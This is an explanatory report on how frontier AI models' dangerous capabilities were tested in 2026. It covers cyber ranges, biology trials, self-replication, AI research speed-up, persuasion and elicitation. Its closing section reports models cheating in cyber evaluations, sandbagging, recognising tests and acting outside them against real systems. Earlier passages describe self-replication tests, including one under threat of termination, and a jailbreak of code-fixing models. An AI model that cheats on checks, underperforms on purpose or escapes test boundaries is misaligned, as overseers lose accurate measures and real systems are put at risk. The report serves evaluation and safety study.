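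Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, on FrontierCyber, a suite of real systems with no planted flaws. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38% (95% Wilson interval about 32–45%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15% (about 11–20%). The intervals are far from overlapping, and because each challenge is a different problem, the result is less likely than one from a single range to depend on the quirks of one target.

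| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

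GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short, well-defined tasks in the Atomic suite at least once. On CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks, it solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One, in a widely used open-source database, let the model run its own code with the database server's privileges. Irregular reproduced it in several versions, including the latest available at the time. Another let an app on an up-to-date phone change or delete text messages that it had permission only to read. The database flaw is much more serious, because an attacker who can reach the server over a network could use it to run commands there and read its data.

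GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws, but hardly any better at avoiding detection, at least on these tasks. It also failed to solve most Medium and Hard challenges. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to "successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

### Zero Energy

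After Mythos completed "The Last Ones", AISI built a series of harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, which describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. AISI spent five months on the network, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the security design.

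Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes it most fully. The network has three parts, for corporate, management and research systems, each with its own accounts and permissions. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and protective software runs on individual computers. The agent starts on a machine that can reach the network but has no login credentials. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part, which it proves by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. It receives no guidance beyond this goal.

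In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers built in a weak path, so a model that failed had missed something. With Zero Energy, a failure could also have meant that no path existed, because nobody could be sure the range was solvable until a model solved it. Success on Zero Energy is stronger evidence of capability than success on the earlier ranges, because the model found a weakness that specialists had overlooked while trying to remove weaknesses.

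| Model | Runs solved | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 74–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | | |

OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6.2 Astra when AISI ran its tests, which took four days and ended on 13 November. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt.

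GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may not always succeed. A model that fails one time in five would still succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol is very unlikely to be luck. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, the chance that all three failures among the fifteen runs would be its own is 1 in 455 if the two models were equally good.

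Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Models solved it the first time AISI used it. Beyond applying known tools, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges.

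### What Zero Energy left out

The most important caveat is that the models could skip the first stage of the attack. AISI had meant them to start outside the company's protected systems and first break into its externally reachable machines. But the range's router was misconfigured, so the models could make their connections appear to come from inside the network and reach internal services directly. They still had no credentials. AISI describes the result as a position of "assumed compromise", as quoted by Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

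This removes a stage of the attack from the test. The results show that the models can take over the research systems once they can reach the internal network, but not that they can get past its outer defences. Such a head start can help a lot, as it did in RAND's tests, where one model saved time and money by building on a different model's progress against the same target. The comparison between models is probably still valid, since the mistake was in the range itself and GPT-5.6 Sol should have had the same opening. In the next version, AISI plans to isolate the network better and test models from two starting positions, one outside and one inside.

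Other conditions also made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could get the models to do.
- No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the intrusion, although automated protection was running on the machines.
- A set of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which shields stored login secrets, was off because it did not work well with the range's virtual machines.
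- The software had only the security updates available before September 2026.

The lack of a security team matters more because evasion was the only skill on which Irregular found no improvement in GPT-6 Astra. A range where nobody is looking for intruders does little to test that skill.

The effect of some other differences is harder to judge. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins, which might have stopped the models or offered them another way in. It also had no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in a working company. Careless users and old systems would probably have helped the models. AISI ran the tests with the internet off, so the models could not look anything up. They also had only to recover one administrator's password, which is far short of stealing a company's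 research or shutting it down.

AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Better scaffolds, bigger budgets or a person steering the agent could all improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The claim is reasonable for ability under test conditions, but the findings do not establish a minimum success rate against real organisations. The NCSC also cautioned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

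"Hardened" also means different things in the two assessments of GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's Elite challenges are the individual systems it predicted would be hardest to break, and the model solved none of them. Zero Energy is a network that follows many good defensive practices but lacks at least one important protection. A company may well resemble Zero Energy more than an Elite challenge, because an attacker can look for a weakness anywhere in how the company's systems fit together.

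AISI calls the pace since April 2026 "striking" and says nothing suggests it will slow. The jump from a weakly defended network to Zero Energy in under eight months supports AISI's description of the pace. Whether it will slow is harder to judge, because there are few results and the latest all come from a single developer. AISI expects to test other companies' models on the range.

### How far behind open-weight models are

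Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict who uses Mythos or Astra and monitor for misuse, but this would not be possible with an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Users can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. The lag between frontier and open-weight models therefore indicates how soon a capability will be available without restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute calls this lag an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare.

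The Trends Report used external data to put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. In mid-2026, AISI's own cyber tests showed a lag of four to seven months. If the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, this lag would mean that the best closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can. The Decoder reported that open-weight models were also much cheaper to run than the closed models whose earlier performance they matched.

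If the lag holds, open-weight models should have matched the April 2026 Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and should match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, uses a slightly shorter lag of four to six months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

Such forecasts depend on open-weight developers keeping up with frontier progress that has sped up. When AISI made its estimate, the gains of April 2026 were among the largest it had seen since it began testing, and The Decoder noted that it was unclear whether open-weight models would match them. AISI planned to examine this question using Kimi K3, an open-weight model that governments later assessed jointly. Coding benchmarks suggested that Kimi K3 could come closer to the frontier than its predecessors had, though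 at a much higher cost than other open models.

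## How are other dangerous capabilities tested?

When an agent breaks into a test network, a program can confirm it by looking for the flag. There is no such marker when a model explains a laboratory technique, helps to build its own successor or changes someone's mind. Evaluators may instead compare the model's answers with those of experts, split the dangerous act into steps that a program can score, or run experiments on people, which usually resemble the real harm most closely but take longer.

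### Biology and chemistry

The quickest test is an exam. The UK AI Security Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, and had people with PhDs or similar experience answer them. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, the best models scored 40% lower than the experts in 2022, overtook them in early 2024, and by 2025 scored 60% higher, which is a score of about 61%. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts.

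AISI also studied whether models help non-experts plan laboratory work. Non-experts who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8–7.9). The increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. For example, if 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone (odds of 1 to 4), about 54% would succeed with a model. This is still a large effect, but it applies to written plans rather than to the laboratory work itself.

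Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help carries over to a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled a dual-use biological workflow. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

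Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). Too few people succeeded for this to be clear evidence that the models don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19% in the two groups. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

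Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In cell culture, the basic skill of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a person with a language model is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as someone without one, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is compatible with no effect, or even a harmful one, but it makes a threefold improvement unlikely. Since they chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than one registered in advance.

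The gap between exam and laboratory results has several possible causes. Models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. But AISI found in its laboratory studies that novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed, though it has not published the figures needed for a comparison.

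Trials of this kind inevitably lag behind the models, because researchers have to register their plans, obtain ethical approval, recruit participants and give them weeks to learn and fail, while developers keep releasing new models. The last session took place on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared six months later. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the final two weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the final few days. Novices may also have become better at using models since the trial. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

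### Self-replication in pieces

A model that could copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control would be hard to shut down. Letting a model try this on the open internet would be reckless, so AISI tests the component skills separately, in simplified and controlled settings. Its RepliBench suite has 20 evaluations, 11 of which AISI has used to track progress over time. They cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. In one task, the model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

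The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these 11 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

A model's average success rate across the stages can be much higher than its chance of completing all of them, so these results don't mean that the models could copy themselves in six attempts out of ten. Suppose a model succeeds at the four stages 90%, 80%, 30% and 20% of the time. Its average is 55%, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four in a row is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 4%. AISI's results were similarly uneven, with models doing best at obtaining money and computing power and struggling to copy themselves and keep their access.

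The 4% could be too low, because an agent that can retry a failed step has a better chance than multiplying the success rates gives. It could also be too high, because the agent would have to go unnoticed throughout, which the separate tests do not require. AISI judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without a prompt. The tests predate the models that completed AISI's cyber ranges in 2026. Current models would probably score higher, because the ranges require some of the same skills as taking over machines and keeping access to them.

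Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory test self-replication from start to finish. Their agent has to set up a complete, working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision, and in one scenario it does so under repeated threats of termination. This shows whether a model can combine the skills that self-replication requires, but only in an environment that the testers built.

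### AI research and the end of METR's scale

No test directly measures how much AI systems could speed up their own development. The best-known substitute is METR's time horizon, which is relevant because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering and machine learning. It uses the formula given earlier for cyber tasks.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
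| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

METR (2026) published the first five figures in January, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the sixth. In between, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the rest. In the January data, the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

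The widening intervals show that the suite is becoming too easy to measure the most capable models. To place a model on the scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR had just increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

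A small calculation shows why 31 long tasks were not enough. On the curve used earlier for an imaginary model, a model with a 40-hour horizon would solve about 80% of eight-hour tasks, and one with an 80-hour horizon about 88%. If all 31 tasks took eight hours, the first model would solve about 25 and the second about 27. METR would have to detect a doubling of the horizon from a difference of two or three tasks, some of which might contain errors.

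METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, together with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In June, METR (2026) found that the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that the organisation could build enough new tasks to measure them. Timing one professional on a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks.

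METR added much longer tasks in November, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relying on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

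The models did worse on tasks in the update that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research requires a lot of this judgement, for instance in choosing which experiment to run, so a week-long horizon on software tasks does not imply that a model could do a week of a researcher's job.

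OpenAI's records of its own research work look much less impressive than METR's chart. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, because they favour tidy tasks that a program can mark.

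He is probably right about the direction, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. METR measures how long tasks take outsiders, who on some tasks were 5 to 18 times slower than a project's own staff. If OpenAI counted the hours its own staff would need, a three-hour task could take an outsider 15 to 54 hours. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved.

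Evaluators can also look for the acceleration itself, which is much closer to the harm than performance on a task suite is. METR spent 11 weeks studying research inside Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and found that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5–2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which shows that such estimates are a poor guide to a whole company's progress. This kind of study requires the company's cooperation and can only detect an acceleration that has already begun.

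### Persuasion

Testing persuasion requires human participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

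AI moved opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 4.6 points more than elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then trained for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Their results did not improve significantly, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

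The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much information it can produce, which suggests that limits on length and speed could reduce that advantage.

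The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation may therefore matter less than the original results suggested, except just before a vote or a payment. Nobody has yet shown what repeated conversations would do.

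### Directness, cost and speed

| Test | How directly it measures the harm | Cost and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry questions | Poorly: knowledge is only one of the things an attacker needs | Cheap to repeat once experts have set the baseline |
| Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Better: real work by novices, but on separate tasks with materials supplied | 153 people for eight weeks; results six months later |
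| Self-replication tasks (AISI) | Partly: simplified steps, with no need to chain them or stay hidden | Automated, so cheap to repeat |
| Software time horizon (METR) | Partly: well-defined tasks that involve little judgement | At least one to two weeks per model, plus paid professionals to time new tasks |
| Persuasion experiments (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Well for the immediate effect, but on paid volunteers and for harmless causes | Thousands of participants, but a typical conversation takes only 10 to 14 minutes |

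Persuasion is the easiest of these domains to test on people, because the experiment can run online and participants can report a change of opinion within minutes. Liu and colleagues instead have one model try to persuade another, which is cheaper but does not measure the effect on people. Biology has no comparable substitute for laboratory experiments.

This matters more now that models outscore experts on the exams. When models did badly, their low scores were a reason to think they could offer little help. By late 2025, every frontier model that AISI tested beat experts on questions about troubleshooting experiments, so these questions no longer provide that reassurance. Evaluators could use laboratory trials to work out how much practical success tends to go with a given exam score, but a single trial with nine successes across both groups is not enough.

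## How do evaluators find the most a model can do?

Completing an attack once shows that a model is capable of it, but a failure proves much less, because another prompt, a longer run or a second try might have worked. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability when evaluators have tried harder to make it succeed.

Repeating a test solves only part of the problem. A model that succeeds on one attempt in four has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures do not rule out a substantial ability. A hundred failures would be much stronger evidence, but only about that model with those tools, instructions and limits. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer's test result as a lower bound, which someone with a better setup may exceed.

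### Refusals, tools and instructions

The model's own refusals are the simplest obstacle to remove. If the developer cooperates, testers can use a version without safeguards, as AISI did on Zero Energy. Otherwise they have to jailbreak the model, or trick it into complying, which can make its answers worse. Riegler and colleagues cite earlier research in which jailbreaks cut accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 92%. Testers could easily mistake that drop for a lack of ability. Switching off safeguards takes almost no computing power, but only the developer can do it for a closed model.

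A better scaffold takes engineering time to build, and it can matter more than the choice of model. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated office work, compares agents with and without written instructions for their tools and general guidance on how to work. This help raised success rates from 0–8% to 39–63%, while the top five models that received it were within 10 percentage points of each other. Without it, 39–65% of runs ended within three steps. The agents without help mostly lacked information, so their scores are a poor measure of what the models could do.

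*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on four scientific tasks, varying five of its features in 432 combinations. The information given to the agent affected its score more than its time limit or the size of the model did. Extra time helped only if the agent also had enough information or a capable enough model. Giving the agent a dedicated checking tool substantially changed how it checked its answer, while asking it to check barely did. All three models came from one family, so the study does not show that information matters more than the difference between an old model and a new one.

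About 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same setup. Testers who try two scaffolds once each may therefore choose the worse one by chance.

Hints also roughly doubled the best system's success rate on Fudan University's web track, which tests cyber attacks, a subject neither study covers. Evaluators have to decide which hints are fair. Instructions for common tools are fair because an attacker could easily supply them, but the location of an unknown flaw usually isn't, because finding it is a large part of the work.

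### Longer runs

Until late 2025, larger token budgets did little to help most models, which lost track of their work or repeated their mistakes. AISI and Irregular then found that newer models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget on cyber tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the first 10 million.

Success rates in AISI's tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

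A higher limit may cost an attacker less than an evaluator, who has to test many tasks. At the 50-million limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in one of its suites would cost about $3,550. A limit 25 times higher could raise that to about $89,000, while an attacker with a single target would pay up to $250 per run. Cost is already a problem for independent researchers. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report that testing several agents on ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, cost tens of thousands of dollars, not counting the engineers' work.

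Larger budgets don't help equally everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports these average gains across six models outside cyber security:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Expanded limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
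| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3* |

*On HealthBench's own point scale.

The gains in software engineering were small partly because the limits were already generous. That doesn't explain the result on HealthBench, where a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. On capture-the-flag cyber tasks, however, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

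The evidence from cyber ranges is more mixed. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was still getting further through the range "The Last Ones" at the limit of 100 million tokens. In later results for five models, including a newer version of Mythos, three were still improving at that limit and two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the end of its ability, while the newer Mythos had little of the range left to complete. The scores for the other three show what they could do with 100 million tokens, and their full ability may be higher.

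Evaluators can use the cost per success to decide when to stop a run. This is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. It is high when runs are too short to succeed, falls as the token limit rises, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point shows what an economical attacker would spend. It does not show the most the model can do, since an attacker who badly wants one particular target may spend much more.

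### More attempts

An attacker can also start again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In April, Mythos completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Across the 95% interval given earlier for the success rate, 11% to 60%, that chance ranges from about 44% to 99%.

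How much repeated attempts help also depends on whether their outcomes are independent. Suppose a model tries to break into many networks and succeeds in 30% of its attempts. It might have a 30% chance on each network, in which case five independent attempts would raise its success rate to 83%. Or it might always break into the same 30% of networks and never into the rest, in which case more attempts would add nothing. To tell these cases apart, evaluators have to repeat each task and report the results for each task separately.

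Real targets may also allow only one try. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes environments that an attacker can reset from those where the effects of earlier attempts persist. Someone studying a copy of a program can start over as often as they like, while repeated failures at a login page may lock the account or alert a defender. The paper therefore measures success within several attempts when the attacker can reset the environment, and on the first attempt when they can't.

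With a fixed budget, evaluators who give a model more attempts have to make each attempt shorter. When the compute study split each model's budget into ten separate runs, average success on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and some of the newest models did worse. The study did not make this comparison for cyber tasks. A 32-step attack probably needs long runs, because an agent that restarts has to repeat the early steps.

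### Practice and training

An attacker can also improve the agent between attempts. Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker could do this with little money and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on hacking tasks from a contest for high-school students. The agent solved 58% of the test tasks on its first attempt. Spending less than $36 on computing, they raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 80%. Having the model revise its instructions after each failure was the most effective method, and worked better than simply trying again.

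They also trained the model on its own successes, using the agent's 33 successful attempts at 54 practice tasks as examples. The model then did better on 36 tasks it had not practised. However, longer training made its attempts more alike, so it gained less from making several. This training also takes more preparation than extra attempts do, and it requires access to the model's weights or a developer's training service.

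The model was weak by current standards and the tasks were easy, so the size of the gain may not carry over to frontier models. But the experiment shows how much an ordinary evaluation can miss. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's tests of o3 and Anthropic's of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several allowed repeated attempts, but none let the agent revise its instructions, train on its successes or redesign its scaffold.

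### The model or the system?

Elicitation can also lead testers to overestimate a model by crediting it with work that its scaffold did. Riegler and colleagues planted nine vulnerabilities in a program of about 550 lines and built a system to find them. The system combined a very small language model, with 1.2 billion parameters, and conventional components: rules that flag suspicious code, hand-made test inputs, and a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. Together, they found all nine vulnerabilities in about four minutes on a laptop.

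Without the hand-made parts, the model could not crash the program by triggering any of the nine flaws. It pointed to two of the faulty lines and correctly identified the type of flaw in only one. In the full system, the rules and hand-made inputs accounted for seven of the nine finds. The model was credited with only one, which another component also found.

Riegler and colleagues had refined the system over five versions using these same flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software. The gap between the two results is more informative, although it comes from one small program and one small model. The team did not test a larger model, which might have needed less help.

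Attackers build systems too, and one who built this system would find all nine flaws, whichever part of it was responsible. Rating only the bare model would miss that danger. However, the attacker could have found most of the flaws without the model, so withholding it would have achieved little. Riegler and colleagues consider the objection that good systems take months of skilled work, so restricting the best models still holds back the typical attacker. They accept this for the typical attacker, but not for states and organised criminals, who have the skills. Others can also reuse a system once someone publishes it.

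The scaffold matters for large models as well. Riegler and colleagues cite *AgentFlow*, a study in which a single model's success rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold.

It makes sense to rate both the whole system and what the model adds to it. The first rating helps testers judge whether an attack is possible, and the second helps them judge whether restricting that model would prevent it. Testers can estimate what the model adds by running the same system with a weaker model, or with none.

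This distinction mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with a US export-control directive. Anthropic understood that the directive was prompted by a jailbreak, which consisted mainly of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. It replied that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The US government lifted the directive on 30 June, after officials tested the safeguards. No agreed method existed for measuring how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

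Evaluators also need to check that a success is real. An early version of Riegler and colleagues' system scored 100% because it read the names of the flaws from comments in the code. In a separate experiment, they made 225 jailbreak attempts on each of two older models. A grading model classified 40% of Claude Sonnet 4's responses as compliant, but one of the researchers read the flagged responses and found no usable harmful content. The grader had often counted well-structured refusals as compliance. Three graders with a stricter scoring guide produced rates between 1.9% and 11.6%.

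### Showing the effort

A reader can judge a low score only if the evaluators explain how they obtained it. AISI and Irregular ask evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and money. The compute study recommends reporting results across a range of budgets, along with how many answers the model could submit and whether it was told when an answer was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Wei and colleagues want evaluators to increase the number of attempts and the length of runs until results stop improving, and to show that the results have levelled off. Riegler and colleagues add that a report should specify which part of the system produced the score.

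When a model's performance levels off, this is useful evidence of its limit, but only for the methods that the evaluators tried. A model that has stopped improving with more tokens may improve again with a better scaffold. Comparisons between models also depend on the budget, because newer models tend to make better use of large budgets. Testing with a small budget therefore hides more of their ability and makes progress look slower than it is.

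Even a thorough evaluation can go out of date. The developer may keep training the model, as Anthropic did between AISI's two tests of Mythos, or someone may build a better scaffold for the same model. Riegler and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models should do thorough elicitation before release, because nobody can recall the models afterwards. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI had not tuned its tests for open models and may have slightly underestimated them in its comparisons.

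## What happens when models cheat, recognise a test or act outside it?

Better tools, longer runs and more attempts show more of what a model can do, but only if the model tries to do the task the testers set. A model that cheats may score above its real ability, and one that underperforms on purpose (sandbagging) scores below it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and so look safer than it is. In 2026, several agents acted outside their tests and attacked real systems. Testers have responded by restricting what agents can access, which may hide some of what the agents can do.

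### Cheating

An agent in a cyber test is supposed to hack, but it cheats if it goes outside the test's boundaries. It may break into the target machine, but not into the machine that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or against the rules and pursues the goal by a route the task should not permit. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

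AISI looked for such actions in its cyber evaluations of five models. It had not prompted any of them to cheat, but all five tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

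The 95% Wilson interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 18%, so the differences between the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't due to chance, if AISI ran the two about equally often. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, though five models from two developers are too few to rule one out. AISI thinks training methods matter more.

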